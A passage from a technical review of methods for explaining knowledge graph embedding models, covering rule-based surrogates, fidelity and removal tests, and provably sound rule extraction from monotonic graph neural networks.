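A total of 7.332 corresponds to a probability of 0.9993. Gusmão and colleagues consider this a useful explanation because people often share a religion with their parents and spouse. The second and third paths may well describe the same marriage recorded in both directions, in which case XKE counts it twice. The bias alone gives a probability of 0.73, so XKE would have output "accept" without any information about his family, and the paths together only raise the probability.

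The same calculation for all five published examples gives the following probabilities.

| Triple | Variant | Bias only | With paths | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis II, religion, Roman Catholic Church | TRUE | 0.73 | 0.999 | accept |
| Ralph Randles Stewart, religion, Mormon | TRUE | 0.33 | 0.18 | reject |
| Philip IV of France, cause of death, animal attack | TRUE | 0.33 | 0.30 | reject |
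| Hypatia, profession, scientist | PRED | 0.19 | 0.91 | accept |
| Guru Dutt, profession, war correspondent | PRED | 0.56 | 0.65 | reject |

Only for Hypatia do the paths change XKE's verdict, and her explanation makes no sense. The rule is

cause of death(x, y) ∧ profession(y, z) ⇒ profession(x, z),

so Hypatia is a scientist because whatever she died of is a scientist. Its weight is 3.746, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by 42. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the embedding's internal structure makes no sense here. The explanation does at least point to something specific that a developer could check. XKE-PRED found this path among triples that TransE accepts, so TransE must have accepted either a person as a cause of death or a cause of death as someone with a profession. TransE's formula doesn't rule this out, since it has no separate treatment for people and diseases.

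The example of Ralph Randles Stewart is harder to interpret. Its only path connects him to a Mormon of the same gender, and the weight of −0.788 makes this evidence against Stewart being a Mormon. Gusmão and colleagues treat this bad reasoning as a reason to trust TransE slightly less. But XKE would have output "reject" anyway, and the weight comes from the logistic regression, so the fault may be in the regression instead.

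Religion has a bias of 1.017 for Francis II but −0.698 for Stewart, and the two profession examples also have different biases. A single logistic regression has only one bias, so these examples probably come from separate fits. If so, the weights can change considerably from one fit to another.

### Do missing paths mean that TransE is inconsistent?

Gusmão and colleagues expected XKE-PRED to be more faithful than XKE-TRUE because its paths come from the model's own predictions. But it was usually less faithful, and even a graph eight times as large as the original did not increase the number of FB13 examples with a path. They suggest this may indicate an inconsistency in how the embedding represents relations. If TransE classifies a conclusion as true but classifies the facts that would normally support it as false, its predictions will contain few useful paths.

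A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the random walks probably missed paths that were in the graph. For k = 3, coverage on FB13 fell from 54.73% with known facts to 33.83% with XKE-PRED's graph, even though adding triples to a graph cannot remove a path. The other possible cause is that XKE-PRED dropped many recorded triples because TransE rejected them. This is less likely, because the published counts imply that practically all the recorded triples served as starting points, and XKE-PRED is supposed to start only from accepted ones. Walks also become less thorough as a graph grows. Dora has two recorded facts, so a random first step has a 1 in 2 chance of following "born in". If TransE accepts eight more facts about her, the chance falls to 1 in 10.

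The FB13 results are further evidence that the search missed paths. A path of three relations links any person with a recorded gender to the religion of everyone else of that gender, which is how XKE connected Stewart to Mormonism. Similar paths exist for nationality and profession. An exhaustive search should therefore find a path for most test triples with these relations, whether true or false. XKE-TRUE found one for only about half of all examples.

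Some of the gaps may also be harmless, because many corrupted triples pair unrelated entities, which a consistent model would not connect. Other gaps may arise because TransE's predictions follow patterns that XKE's rules cannot express, such as those longer than four relations or those that include a constant. XKE-PRED also leaves gaps because it expands its graph only near known triples. On NELL186, the average number of paths per example rose from 71 with known facts to 337 with k = 7, but coverage hardly changed, so most of the new paths joined entities that already had a path between them.

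*On the Effectiveness of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) provides better evidence for inconsistency than the low coverage does. It compares the rules that a mining program finds in a knowledge base before and after an embedding model completes it. Several spurious rules appeared after TransE had added its predictions, and the rules differed greatly between embedding models. This approach examines the predicted facts directly, so it does not depend on whether a surrogate finds a path for a particular triple. Errors in TransE also add up along a chain, which is another reason to expect some inconsistency. TransE is therefore quite plausibly inconsistent, but XKE's coverage is a poor measure of how inconsistent it is.

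### Later surrogates

In *Explaining latent-based models for link prediction in knowledge graphs*, Latour (2021) replaced random walks with the rule miner AMIE. For each relation, the program collects the test triples, adds corrupted ones and labels them all with TransE's predictions. It adds the training facts, and AMIE mines the combined set for rules whose conclusion is that relation. These rules become the inputs to a linear surrogate.

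A rule can also count against a triple in this method. Each rule's input is its confidence if it derives the triple, the negative of its confidence if it derives a different answer, and zero otherwise. The birthplace rule for nationality has a confidence of 0.5 in the family knowledge base, so its input is 0.5 for (Clara, nationality, UK) and −0.5 for (Clara, nationality, Portugal). XKE has no direct equivalent, because a path to the UK is not a feature of the triple about Portugal.

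The fidelity was 94.1% on FB15k-237, measured on 8,755 triples, but only 48.7% on WN18RR, where it is very uncertain because it was measured on just 41 triples. The FB15k-237 figure also needs caution, because TransE classified only 50.6% of those triples correctly. If half the triples are true, a model that accepts everything is 50% accurate, and a surrogate that also accepts everything matches it perfectly. Without the share of triples that TransE accepted, 94.1% could mean that the rules describe the model very well or only that TransE gave almost every triple the same label, which is easy to imitate. Latour recommends reading such scores together with coverage, the share of facts for which the surrogate provides an explanation.

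In *Faithfully Explaining Predictions of Knowledge Embeddings*, Polleti and Cozman fit a separate surrogate around each prediction instead of imitating the whole model. They call XKE's fidelity relatively low and doubt that a simple model can mimic a complex one everywhere. They also ask why anyone would keep the black box if a faithful, readable model existed. To explain a prediction about Dom Pedro II's religion, their method samples points near his vector and uses the embedding model to compute each point's features. For the path "spouse, then gender", it takes the model's top prediction for the spouse, Teresa, and then for Teresa's gender. It then fits a sparse logistic regression, which gives most features a weight of zero, to the model's predictions about religion at those points.

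This avoids missing paths because the model always gives a top answer. But it gives one even when no correct answer exists, such as for the spouse of a person who never married. The TransE model ranked the correct entity first for only about 23% of FB13 test questions, so many of the "facts" in an explanation may be false. False facts are acceptable when the goal is to describe the model, as in XKE-PRED, but a user could easily mistake them for real facts about the person.

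The group behind XKE returned to using paths in the input graph. *Explaining Completions Produced by Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (Ruschel, Gusmao et al., 2019) explains predictions by sequences of relations. *Explaining answers generated by knowledge graph embeddings* (Ruschel, Gusmao and Cozman, 2024) uses contextual and heuristic cues to search for paths and expresses the explanations as logical rules.

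By 2025 most work on explaining embedding models dealt with individual predictions. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, mention readable models of the whole embedding as a complementary approach, but focus on finding the training triples behind a single prediction. Some methods they review also train surrogates to reproduce the embedding's scores, but these are graph neural networks rather than rules. Such a network can test whether a few triples are enough to produce a prediction. Retraining the embedding on those triples is a difficult way to test this, because the embedding needs more context than they provide.

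*Hakken* (2026), a system for predicting scientific discoveries, uses a similar surrogate. Measuring how much a set of triples influences a prediction would normally require adding or removing them and retraining the model each time. *Hakken* instead trains a graph neural network, GraphSAGE, once and uses it to estimate how the original model's score would change if the training graph were different. This saves computation, but the surrogate's parameters are no easier to read than the embedding's.

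## Rules about named entities and explanations of single predictions

A surrogate that uses only path rules can miss patterns that an embedding model has learned. "People with UK nationality speak English" becomes a path rule only if the knowledge base also links countries to languages. A surrogate for a whole relation gives each rule a single weight, even if the rule matters for footballers and not for politicians. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Galárraga, 2023) tests rules that name entities as a remedy for the first problem, and surrogates that cover a small group of triples or a single prediction as a remedy for the second.

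### Adding constants and narrowing the scope

The procedure resembles Latour's, in which AMIE mines rules for a linear surrogate. It mines rules for rejecting triples as well as for accepting them. One rule might be "nationality(x, UK) ⇒ the model accepts speaks(x, English)". Each true test triple comes with two corrupted ones, one with a different head and one with a different tail. A small logistic regression sets the embedding model's threshold for accepting triples at the score where a triple is equally likely to be true or false. A second logistic regression sets each rule's weight.

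AMIE looked for rules with up to two conditions, because searching for longer rules with constants would have taken too long. It kept every rule that made at least two correct predictions and had a precision of at least 10%, which is a low threshold.

Galárraga compared surrogates with three scopes. A global surrogate covers all the triples of a relation. A local surrogate covers one group of true triples, after a clustering program has sorted them into two to six groups by the vectors of their heads and tails. A per-instance surrogate explains one triple and learns only from triples that share its head or tail.

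Fidelity is measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that the surrogate gives a higher probability to a random triple the model accepts than to a random one it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Unlike the share of matching classifications, ROC-AUC does not give a high score to a surrogate that rejects everything. The figures below are for FB15k-237, on the 30% of triples held out from fitting. HolE is another bilinear model.

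| Model | No constants: global | Local | Per-instance | Constants: global | Local | Per-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| TransE | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| HolE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Including constants in the rules made far more difference than narrowing the scope. Narrowing the scope made the rules without constants worse, probably because a good general rule needs varied examples.

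Ranking was harder to imitate than classification, at least for heads. Global rules without constants had an MRR of 0.13 for ComplEx when ranking heads. Adding constants raised this to 0.31, and per-instance surrogates with constants reached 0.44. For tails, the MRR was already 0.97 without constants. Galárraga points out that naming Joe Biden's nationality (a tail) is easier than finding every American (the heads).

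The results were much weaker on WN18RR and YAGO3-10. Without constants, AMIE found no usable rules on either dataset, because they have only 11 and 37 relations to combine. The next table therefore shows only rules with constants.

| Model | WN18RR: global | Local | Per-instance | YAGO3-10: global | Local | Per-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
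| TransE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| HolE | – | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On WN18RR the global rules were barely better than guessing, and narrower scopes helped. The 0.00 for ComplEx would mean that the surrogate put every rejected triple above every accepted one, which probably reflects a tiny test set. The results also depend heavily on the measure. The global surrogate for ComplEx on WN18RR scored only 0.55 for classification but had an MRR of 0.93 for ranking heads.

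### How far to trust the higher fidelity

Allowing constants also changed which predictions the surrogates could explain. These are the counts for ComplEx on FB15k-237, which has 237 relations:

| Rules | Scope | Number of rules | Relations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constants | global | 730 | 18 |
| No constants | local | 1,505 | 62 |
| With constants | global | 112,000 | 58 |
| With constants | local | 507,000 | 130 |

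Wider coverage is an advantage, but it complicates the comparison. If the averages leave out relations without any rules, then 0.71 is an average over 18 relations and 0.93 is an average over 58, and some of the added relations may be easier to imitate. The per-instance figures are even more selective. For HolE, the best-covered model, the program found rules for only 2,782 of about 20,000 facts.

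For TransE with global scope, the number of rules grew from about 1,000 to 193,000, of which 134,000 kept a non-zero weight. The regression had only about 43,000 examples (70% of FB15k-237's 20,466 test triples, plus two corrupted triples for each), or about one for every three rules with a non-zero weight. With more weights than examples, many different sets of weights can fit equally well. The surrogate may still predict how the model classifies new triples, but the weight of any one rule is weak evidence about the model.

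The published formula for the surrogate's inputs is also questionable because it uses the embedding model's classification of the triple, which the surrogate has to predict. It multiplies a rule's confidence by 1 if the model accepts the triple and by −1 if the model rejects it, so applying the formula to held-out triples would reveal part of the answer. The poor results on WN18RR suggest that the program did something slightly different, but the description is too unclear to confirm this.

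### Does "author" imply "male"?

Individual rules with constants are easy to understand. One rule for TransE infers US nationality from birth in Chicago, and one for ComplEx infers it from having lived in Brooklyn. Local surrogates can also separate topics. For a relation that gives a team's sport, the local surrogates for HolE included one rule for a group of triples about athletes in general and an equivalent rule for a group about the 2010 football World Cup.

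Another rule extracted from ComplEx is "profession(x, Author) ⇒ gender(x, male)". Galárraga takes it as a sign that embeddings reproduce biases in their data, and traces this bias to Wikipedia's known gender imbalance. Path rules cannot express this pattern because they cannot include specific entities such as "Author" or "male". A developer who saw this rule would have good reason to check how the model handles female authors.

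The rule does not prove that the model treats them badly, however. Suppose a test set contains 100 authors, 80 men and 20 women, and consider three invented models:

| Model | Accepts "male" for the 80 men | Accepts "male" for the 20 women | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Calls every author male | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Calls everyone male | 80 | 20 | 100% |

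All three models could yield the rule linking "author" to "male", which needed a precision of only 10%. The first model makes no mistakes about gender. The third makes many, but they are unrelated to profession. Only the second predicts "male" from "author".

A rule that matches a model's output therefore does not necessarily describe what caused it. Galárraga acknowledges that such rules "do not shed light on causality". Checking the predictions for women authors would show whether the first model is the one in use, and comparing them with predictions for women in other professions would help distinguish the other two. Higher fidelity alone would not identify the model, because the rule already agrees perfectly with both of the faulty models.

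The same caution applies to comparisons between models. ComplEx had global rules with constants for 47 relations, and it had rules in common with TransE for only 3 of them. Galárraga concludes that the two models do not seem to rely on the same information. That may be right, but Méroué and colleagues found large differences even between training runs of the same model. A fair comparison would also need to show how many rules two runs of ComplEx have in common.

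### Necessary and sufficient facts

A more direct way to look for causes is to change the training data and see whether the prediction changes. The explanation is then a set of training triples. Lonardi and colleagues define the two usual kinds:

- A **necessary explanation** is the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, does the most damage to the prediction's rank.
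- A **sufficient explanation** is the smallest set that preserves the prediction's rank as well as possible when the model trains on that set alone.

In the family example, (Dora, born in, Leeds) might be necessary for the prediction that Dora is British. Removing it and retraining the model would show whether UK falls in the ranking of her possible nationalities.

Sufficiency is much harder to test on the embedding model itself, so some methods use a graph neural network that imitates it. One such method retrains this network on the explanation while keeping the vectors of distant entities fixed. Those vectors came from the whole knowledge base, so the network still uses information from outside the explanation.

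Kelpie (Rossi et al., 2022) uses another substitute, copying the facts to other entities and checking whether the prediction follows. To test Dora's birthplace, it would add (Ana, born in, Leeds), retrain, and see whether UK ranks higher among Ana's possible nationalities. Kelpie averages the result over ten entities, less than 0.1% of the entities in FB15k-237.

This substitute can only copy facts that mention the original entity. The birthplace rule also depends on (Leeds, located in, UK), but Kelpie's sufficient explanation can never include that triple because it does not mention Dora. Lonardi and colleagues make the same point with a chain from Paris through Île-de-France and France to Europe, of which Kelpie would return only the first link.

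### Four ways to find the important facts

Most methods estimate the effect of removing a fact instead of fully retraining the model for every candidate.

| Method | How it selects facts | Facts it considers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | estimates the change in score from the slope of the training loss | those with the same tail as the prediction | 1 |
| Data Poisoning | shifts the head's vector to lower the prediction's score, then looks for facts whose scores also fall | those with the same head, or one step away | fixed, often 1 |
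| AnyBURL explainer | finds the most confident rule that derives the prediction, then picks a fact the rule uses | those that share an entity with the prediction | 1 |
| Kelpie | removes facts and retrains only the vectors around the head | 10 to 30 facts about the head, chosen for short paths to the tail | up to 4 |

The AnyBURL explainer is the closest of these to rule distillation. It learns its rules from the knowledge base, without using the internals of the embedding model. If removing the facts it selects harms the model's predictions, that is some evidence that the model depends on the same facts as the rules.

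### Judging length and effect together

Longer explanations have an unfair advantage in a removal test, because removing four facts usually weakens a prediction more than removing one. Lonardi and colleagues therefore propose judging explanations by both length and effect. One explanation is better than another only if it is shorter without being less effective, or more effective without being longer. If removing one fact moves a prediction from 1st place to 16th, and removing two facts moves it to 31st, neither explanation is better than the other.

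They also object to relying on MRR alone. If two predictions start in second place, moving both to third gives an MRR of 0.33, while moving just one to fourth gives 0.38, although the total change is two places in both cases. They suggest also reporting the average number of places lost, or comparing only predictions that start at the same rank.

To illustrate the proposal, they trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 and chose 50 test triples that the model ranked first. For each method, they removed all 50 explanations at once and retrained the model.

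| Method | Facts per explanation | Average places lost | Still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 96% |

Kelpie had the largest effect, but it used almost four times as many facts as Data Poisoning for about twice the effect. Neither beats the other by the combined standard, and Data Poisoning beats the remaining three. On average, CRIAGE looks almost as effective as the AnyBURL explainer, but it changed only two predictions, and judging by the published figures, one of these fell from first place to seventh.

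Most predictions still ranked first whichever method chose the facts to remove. Even removing Kelpie's explanations left 36 of the 50 in first place, so those supposedly necessary facts were usually not needed to keep the top rank.

### Retraining changes predictions by itself

Méroué and colleagues' training runs differed considerably on identical data, so a prediction can also drop after retraining for reasons unrelated to the removed facts. A removal test therefore needs a control in which the model is retrained with no facts removed.

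Wehner and colleagues included this control when they tested KGEPrisma, their method for finding rules near a single prediction. For each model, they selected 30 validation triples that it ranked first, removed the explanations and retrained from scratch. They repeated this ten times, and also tried removing random paths. The table shows the share of predictions still ranked first on FB15k-237. The ConvE model uses a convolutional network.

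| Facts removed | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 78% | 71% |
| Random path from anywhere | 93% | 69% | 54% |
| Random path at the head or tail | 93% | 51% | 64% |
| AnyBURL explainer's choice | 92% | 25% | 16% |
| Data Poisoning's choice | 92% | 26% | 22% |
| Kelpie's choice | 90% | 27% | 30% |
| KGEPrisma's choice, best version for each model | 91% | 0% | 0% |

With DistMult, 22% of the predictions lost first place after retraining alone, and 49% did after a random path near the prediction was removed. These controls make the 75% loss for the AnyBURL explainer less impressive, but it is still well above them, as is the explainer's result for ConvE. The AnyBURL explainer also did about as well as Data Poisoning and Kelpie, which both use the embedding model's own vectors. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences among these three mean little.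 Still, the comparison suggests that DistMult and ConvE depend on many of the same facts as ordinary rules.

No method did clearly better than chance for TransE. Wehner and colleagues report that the TransE predictions were mostly self-loops, such as a relation that connects Kansas City to itself, and suggest that the model has to memorize them. A simpler explanation is that, under TransE's formula, a relation vector near zero produces self-loops for all entities at once. Removing a few facts about Kansas City would hardly change that vector.

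KGEPrisma's perfect result for DistMult needs some caution because the test removes every triple in an explanation, however many there are, so a method can do better simply by choosing more triples. With two of KGEPrisma's three versions, DistMult's MRR fell to a rounded 0.00, which means the correct answers typically dropped by hundreds of places. This could happen because the predictions depended on the removed triples, or because too few triples were left for the model to learn good entity vectors.

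Lonardi and colleagues did not run a control that retrained the model without removing facts, but CRIAGE's result partly serves as one. Removing the 50 facts CRIAGE chose and retraining left 48 predictions unchanged, so retraining alone probably changed few predictions. This makes the 14 predictions that changed with Kelpie hard to dismiss as noise, although removing the same number of facts at random would be a better comparison.

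### From a necessary fact to a rule

Unlike matching outputs, a removal test with proper controls provides causal evidence. It can show that a model would have made a different prediction if certain facts had been missing from its training data, but it can still give a misleading picture of why the model made the prediction.

Methods that remove one fact at a time can miss facts that are redundant with each other. For example, Dora was born in Leeds and is the mother of Ben, who is British. If either fact is enough for the model to predict that she is British, removing just one has no effect, so such a method would find neither important. Kelpie can detect such redundancy by removing combinations of up to four facts, but no more.

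Another problem is that explanations can interact. Retraining separately for each prediction takes a lot of computation, so researchers remove the explanations for many predictions together and retrain once. Sun, Shi and Tong (2024) argue in *eXpath* that this is usually harmless if there are few predictions and they involve different entities. But removing (Leeds, located in, UK) to explain Dora's nationality could also affect the predictions for Ben and Clara.

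A clear effect shows which fact the prediction depends on, but not which rule the model learned. If removing (Dora, born in, Leeds) lowers the rank of UK, the model may have learned that people have the nationality of the country where they were born, or only that people born in Leeds are British, which is a rule with a constant. Removing (Leeds, located in, UK) instead could distinguish the two. This should weaken the prediction if the model uses the general rule, but not if it uses the rule about Leeds.

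Sun and colleagues attach rules to each fact to try to show why it supports the prediction. Their program collects paths of up to three relations between the two entities of a prediction and keeps those that form high-confidence rules. It also adds rules with constants, then selects facts by how many rules they appear in and how confident those rules are. Combining these explanations with those from other methods improved results by about 20% on two main measures. In sparse knowledge bases, however, single facts without a path sometimes had more effect. The rules' confidence is also calculated from the recorded facts, so the removal test is stronger evidence for the choice of facts than for the rules attached to them.

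A rule can also seem convincing because it makes sense to a reader, even if it doesn't reflect what the model learned. DistMult predicted that the actor Jesse Eisenberg's net worth is in US dollars. KGEPrisma explained this by his appearances in films with dollar budgets, while the AnyBURL explainer used an award nomination he shared with Bill Hader. Wehner and colleagues consider only the first explanation sensible. But an embedding model can easily learn a senseless association, such as one between award nominees and dollars, and a faithful explanation would then look senseless too.

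None of these tests shows what causes what in the real world. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a treatment because two drugs interact. Removing the interaction may change the prediction, but only laboratory experiments can show whether the interaction affects the treatment.

### Tests that avoid retraining

Some methods check explanations without retraining the embedding model. *LinkLogic* (2024) uses paths to explain single predictions on FB13 and measures how closely each explanation fits the embedding model's scores. Its evaluation covers 1,300 explanations of true, false and nonsensical triples. Scoring each explanation separately can help a user spot a poor fit that an average would hide, but the score measures only agreement with the model, not whether the explanation identifies what caused the prediction.

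Graph neural networks make sufficiency easier to test. They take the knowledge base as input for each prediction, so a researcher can give a trained network a small part of the graph and check whether it still predicts the answer. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) does this with path-based networks. It scores every triple for its importance to a question, then uses random walks to favour triples that connect to each other. Its explanations contain 25 to 1,000 triples.

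A network trained on a whole knowledge base may fail this test on 25 triples simply because it was never trained on such a small graph. Kubo and colleagues therefore guide the search with a second network, which they train on graphs with many triples missing, especially triples far from the entity in question. The final test still uses the original network.

The method beat the other explainers at most explanation sizes on four datasets. On FB15k-237, it needed at least 75 triples to overtake PG-Explainer, an older method that does not require connected explanations. Plain random walks from the entities in the question matched or beat several trained explainers on WN18RR and NELL-995, so much of the method's success may come from choosing connected triples near the question. The search is designed to preserve the true answer, whatever the network originally predicted, so it is poorly suited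 to explaining the network's mistakes. The test cannot be applied directly to TransE or RESCAL, because their scores depend on stored vectors and not on a graph supplied with the question.

Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *GRAINSACK*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone guess the link predictor's answer. Their software uses a large language model in place of a human judge and prompts it to complete a triple such as (Dora, nationality, ?), first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 if it makes no difference. A guess counts as right if it matches the link predictor's answer, even if that answer is false.

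This test avoids the noise of retraining and measures something users care about. The software can also check the language model's judgements against existing collections of explanations, one of which includes ratings by people. Barile and colleagues describe the software and give example setups, but they have not yet published a comparison of explanation methods. A high score would also not show that the explanation identifies what caused the embedding model's prediction. If the explanation is that Dora was born in Leeds, the language model will probably guess "UK" from its own knowledge of geography, whether or not the embedding model used her birthplace.

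## Rules proved to match the network

A fidelity score covers only the tested triples, so it cannot show whether a surrogate fails on others. For some networks, researchers can prove that a rule never contradicts the network, whatever the input facts.

### Soundness and completeness

For any dataset D (a finite set of facts), let M(D) be the set of triples that a model accepts when given D as input, and let R(D) be the set of triples that a rule set derives from D in one round of application.

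- The rule set is **sound** for the model if R(D) is contained in M(D) for every D.
- It is **complete** if M(D) is contained in R(D) for every D.
- It is **equivalent** to the model, or faithful, if it is both.

Fidelity does not distinguish incomplete rule sets from unsound ones. Suppose a model accepts 10 of 1,000 triples. One rule set derives 8 of the 10 and nothing else, while another derives all 10 and 2 that the model rejects. Both have a fidelity of 99.8%, but the first is incomplete and the second is unsound. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, since an empty rule set is always sound and a rule set that derives every possible triple is always complete. Like fidelity, both properties compare the rules only with the model, so a sound rule can be false about the world.

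These definitions require a model that takes a dataset as input, and the original TransE, RESCAL and NTN do not. If someone adds the fact that Eva was born in Leeds, these models have no vector for Eva, and a new fact about Dora changes none of their scores. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) point out in *DRUM* that such models need retraining on the whole knowledge base before they can use new entities. Retraining could count as part of the model, but different random seeds give different results, so M(D) would not be a fixed set.

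A graph neural network avoids this problem by computing the vectors from the facts. Each entity starts with a simple vector, such as a list of ones and zeros for its types. Each layer of the network then updates the vector of every entity v:

new v = σ(b + A v + the sum over relations r of Bᵣ · agg(vectors of v's r-neighbours)).

The matrices A and Bᵣ and the vector b are the same for all entities. The function agg combines the neighbours' vectors by taking the maximum, sum or mean of each coordinate, and σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last layer, a function such as the one in RESCAL or DistMult scores each pair of entities. Eva gets a vector if her birthplace is in the input, so M(D) is well defined for any D.

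### Neural-LP and DRUM

Two earlier models designed to produce rules also take a dataset as input. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, which stores no entity vectors. For each possible conclusion, it learns a weight for every relation at every step of a path. A path's weight is the product of its steps' weights, and a triple's score is the sum of the weights of all paths that join its two entities. A program prints each type of path as a rule, with the path's weight as the rule's confidence.

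Multiplying step weights can create unwanted rules. For example, "brother-in-law of" has two correct rules, "husband of, then sister of" and "brother of, then wife of". If each relation has a weight of 0.5 at its own step, both paths have a weight of 0.25. Two wrong paths then have the same weight. These are "husband of, then wife of", which makes a man his own brother-in-law, and "brother of, then sister of", which makes brothers into brothers-in-law. Sadeghian and colleagues proved that this type of model cannot avoid such mixtures. Their model, DRUM, adds up several separate sets of weights, and with enough sets it can represent any collection of path rules without extra ones.

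The mixed rules at least describe accurately what the model does. Both models also count paths, which a Horn rule cannot do, and this is a more serious problem for distillation. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a DRUM model that diagnoses flu. Its only path is "contact, then diagnosis", with a weight of 1, and it accepts scores above 1.5.

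| Flu patients Alice has met | Score | Model's verdict | Printed rule derives flu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | reject | yes |
| two | 2 | accept | yes |

Printing the rule "contact(x, y) ∧ diagnosis(y, z) ⇒ diagnosis(x, z)" makes the rule set unsound. Leaving it out makes the rule set incomplete. Adding a second contact to the body does not help, because both variables can stand for the same patient. An exact rule needs an inequality:

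contact(x, y₁) ∧ diagnosis(y₁, z) ∧ contact(x, y₂) ∧ diagnosis(y₂, z) ∧ y₁ ≠ y₂ ⇒ diagnosis(x, z).

In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik had already found the same problem in Neural-LP. A high enough cut-off for printing rules guarantees soundness, but no procedure can produce an equivalent set of plain Horn rules for every Neural-LP model. On standard benchmarks, the printed rules derived only a fraction of the trained models' predictions. If the model takes the maximum over paths instead of the sum, the number of paths no longer matters and the printed rules match the model exactly. This change had little effect on Neural-LP's performance. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues keep the counting and extract rules with inequalities. This extraction can take too long, so they also offer two restricted versions of the model.

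Newer rule-learning models still have similar problems. *GLIDR* (2025) tried several ways of turning the model's weights into rules and found that none worked best for every rule. One extracted rule for "niece" was a compromise between a rule about uncles and a rule about aunts.

### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, studied R-GCN, a widely used graph neural network. Their version sums over neighbours and has a node for each pair of entities instead of a separate score function. They trained it on ordinary benchmarks and on datasets to which they had added the consequences of known rules. On one of these, where most of the true test triples followed from simple rules, R-GCN classified 99.66% of the test triples correctly. Yet they proved that no Horn rule was sound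 for that model, or for any other R-GCN they trained in the normal way.

Negative weights can stop a rule from matching the network, because extra facts can lower a score. Suppose a network adds 3 to the score of a nationality if the person's birthplace fits, subtracts 0.1 for each friend, and accepts scores of at least 1. A rule that infers nationality from birthplace then works for people with up to 20 friends, but fails for someone with 21, whose score is 0.9. Adding conditions to the rule cannot fix this, because a Horn rule cannot require that other facts be absent. Morris and colleagues showed that for every relation in the trained networks, adding enough facts of some kind would push the score below any threshold.

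Setting negative weights to zero during training makes it possible to check every rule. On datasets built only from ordinary rules, accuracy fell only slightly or even rose. With a dataset based on rules of the form "r₁ implies r₂", accuracy was 98.75%, compared with 98.87% without the change, and all the rules used to build the dataset were sound for the network. Accuracy fell much more on a dataset that also contained rules with a negated condition. An intermediate method, also tested, sets just enough small weights to zero to make a given share of the relations' scores monotonic, meaning that new facts can never lower them.

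| Share of scores that must be monotonic | Accuracy | Known Horn rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 89.0% | 0% |
| Above 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| Above 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| Above 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is a doubtful sign that a network has learned the underlying rules. That is reasonable, but soundness is a very strict test. It considers all possible datasets, including ones in which a person has a million friends, so a rule could match a network on every dataset anyone will ever use and still be unsound. The proof therefore shows that the rules are inexact, but they may still describe the network well. Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

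### Networks that new facts cannot talk out of a prediction

Horn rules are monotonic, meaning that adding facts to a dataset never removes a conclusion. A network that is also monotonic is much easier to compare with them. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* introduced networks of this kind that take the maximum over neighbours, and Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to sums in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*. (Datalog is a language for sets of if-then rules.) These networks could predict a relation only between two entities that already appeared together in a fact. Morris and colleagues removed this limitation in 2025 by adding score functions, which can score any pair.

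Two conditions make the whole model monotonic. First, the matrices in the network must have no negative entries, and σ must never decrease as its input grows or give a negative result. Adding a fact then never lowers any number in an entity's vector. Second, raising any number in the head or tail vector must never lower the score.

RESCAL meets the second condition if its relation matrices have no negative entries, because its score is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers. The same restriction works for DistMult. NTN qualifies if its parameters are non-negative and a function such as ReLU replaces tanh. TransE cannot qualify, because its formula subtracts the tail. For any relation vector, raising the tail far enough lowers the score. For example, with one coordinate, a head of 0 and a relation of 2, raising the tail from 2 to 3 lowers the score from 0 to −1. ComplEx also contains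 a subtraction, and removing it would leave a severely limited model.

Under this restriction, no fact can make a triple less likely. A monotonic model can learn that people born in Leeds are more likely to be British, but not that people born in Porto are less likely to be.

### Checking one rule

A rule needs testing only on the smallest datasets that satisfy its body. Any larger dataset that satisfies the body contains a copy of one of these, possibly with different entity names. The network makes the corresponding predictions for the copy because its output doesn't depend on entities' names, and the extra facts in the larger dataset can't remove those predictions.

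Take the rule

person(x) ∧ born in(x, y) ⇒ lives in(x, y)

and an invented one-layer network. Each entity starts with a single number, 1 for a person and 0 for anything else. Its final vector has two numbers: its own starting number, and the highest starting number of anyone born there (0 if nobody was). The score for "lives in" is 2 × the head's first number × the tail's second number, and the threshold is 1.5. This is RESCAL's formula with a single non-zero entry in the matrix.

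The rule has two variables, so the check uses two made-up entities, a and b, and substitutes them in every possible way.

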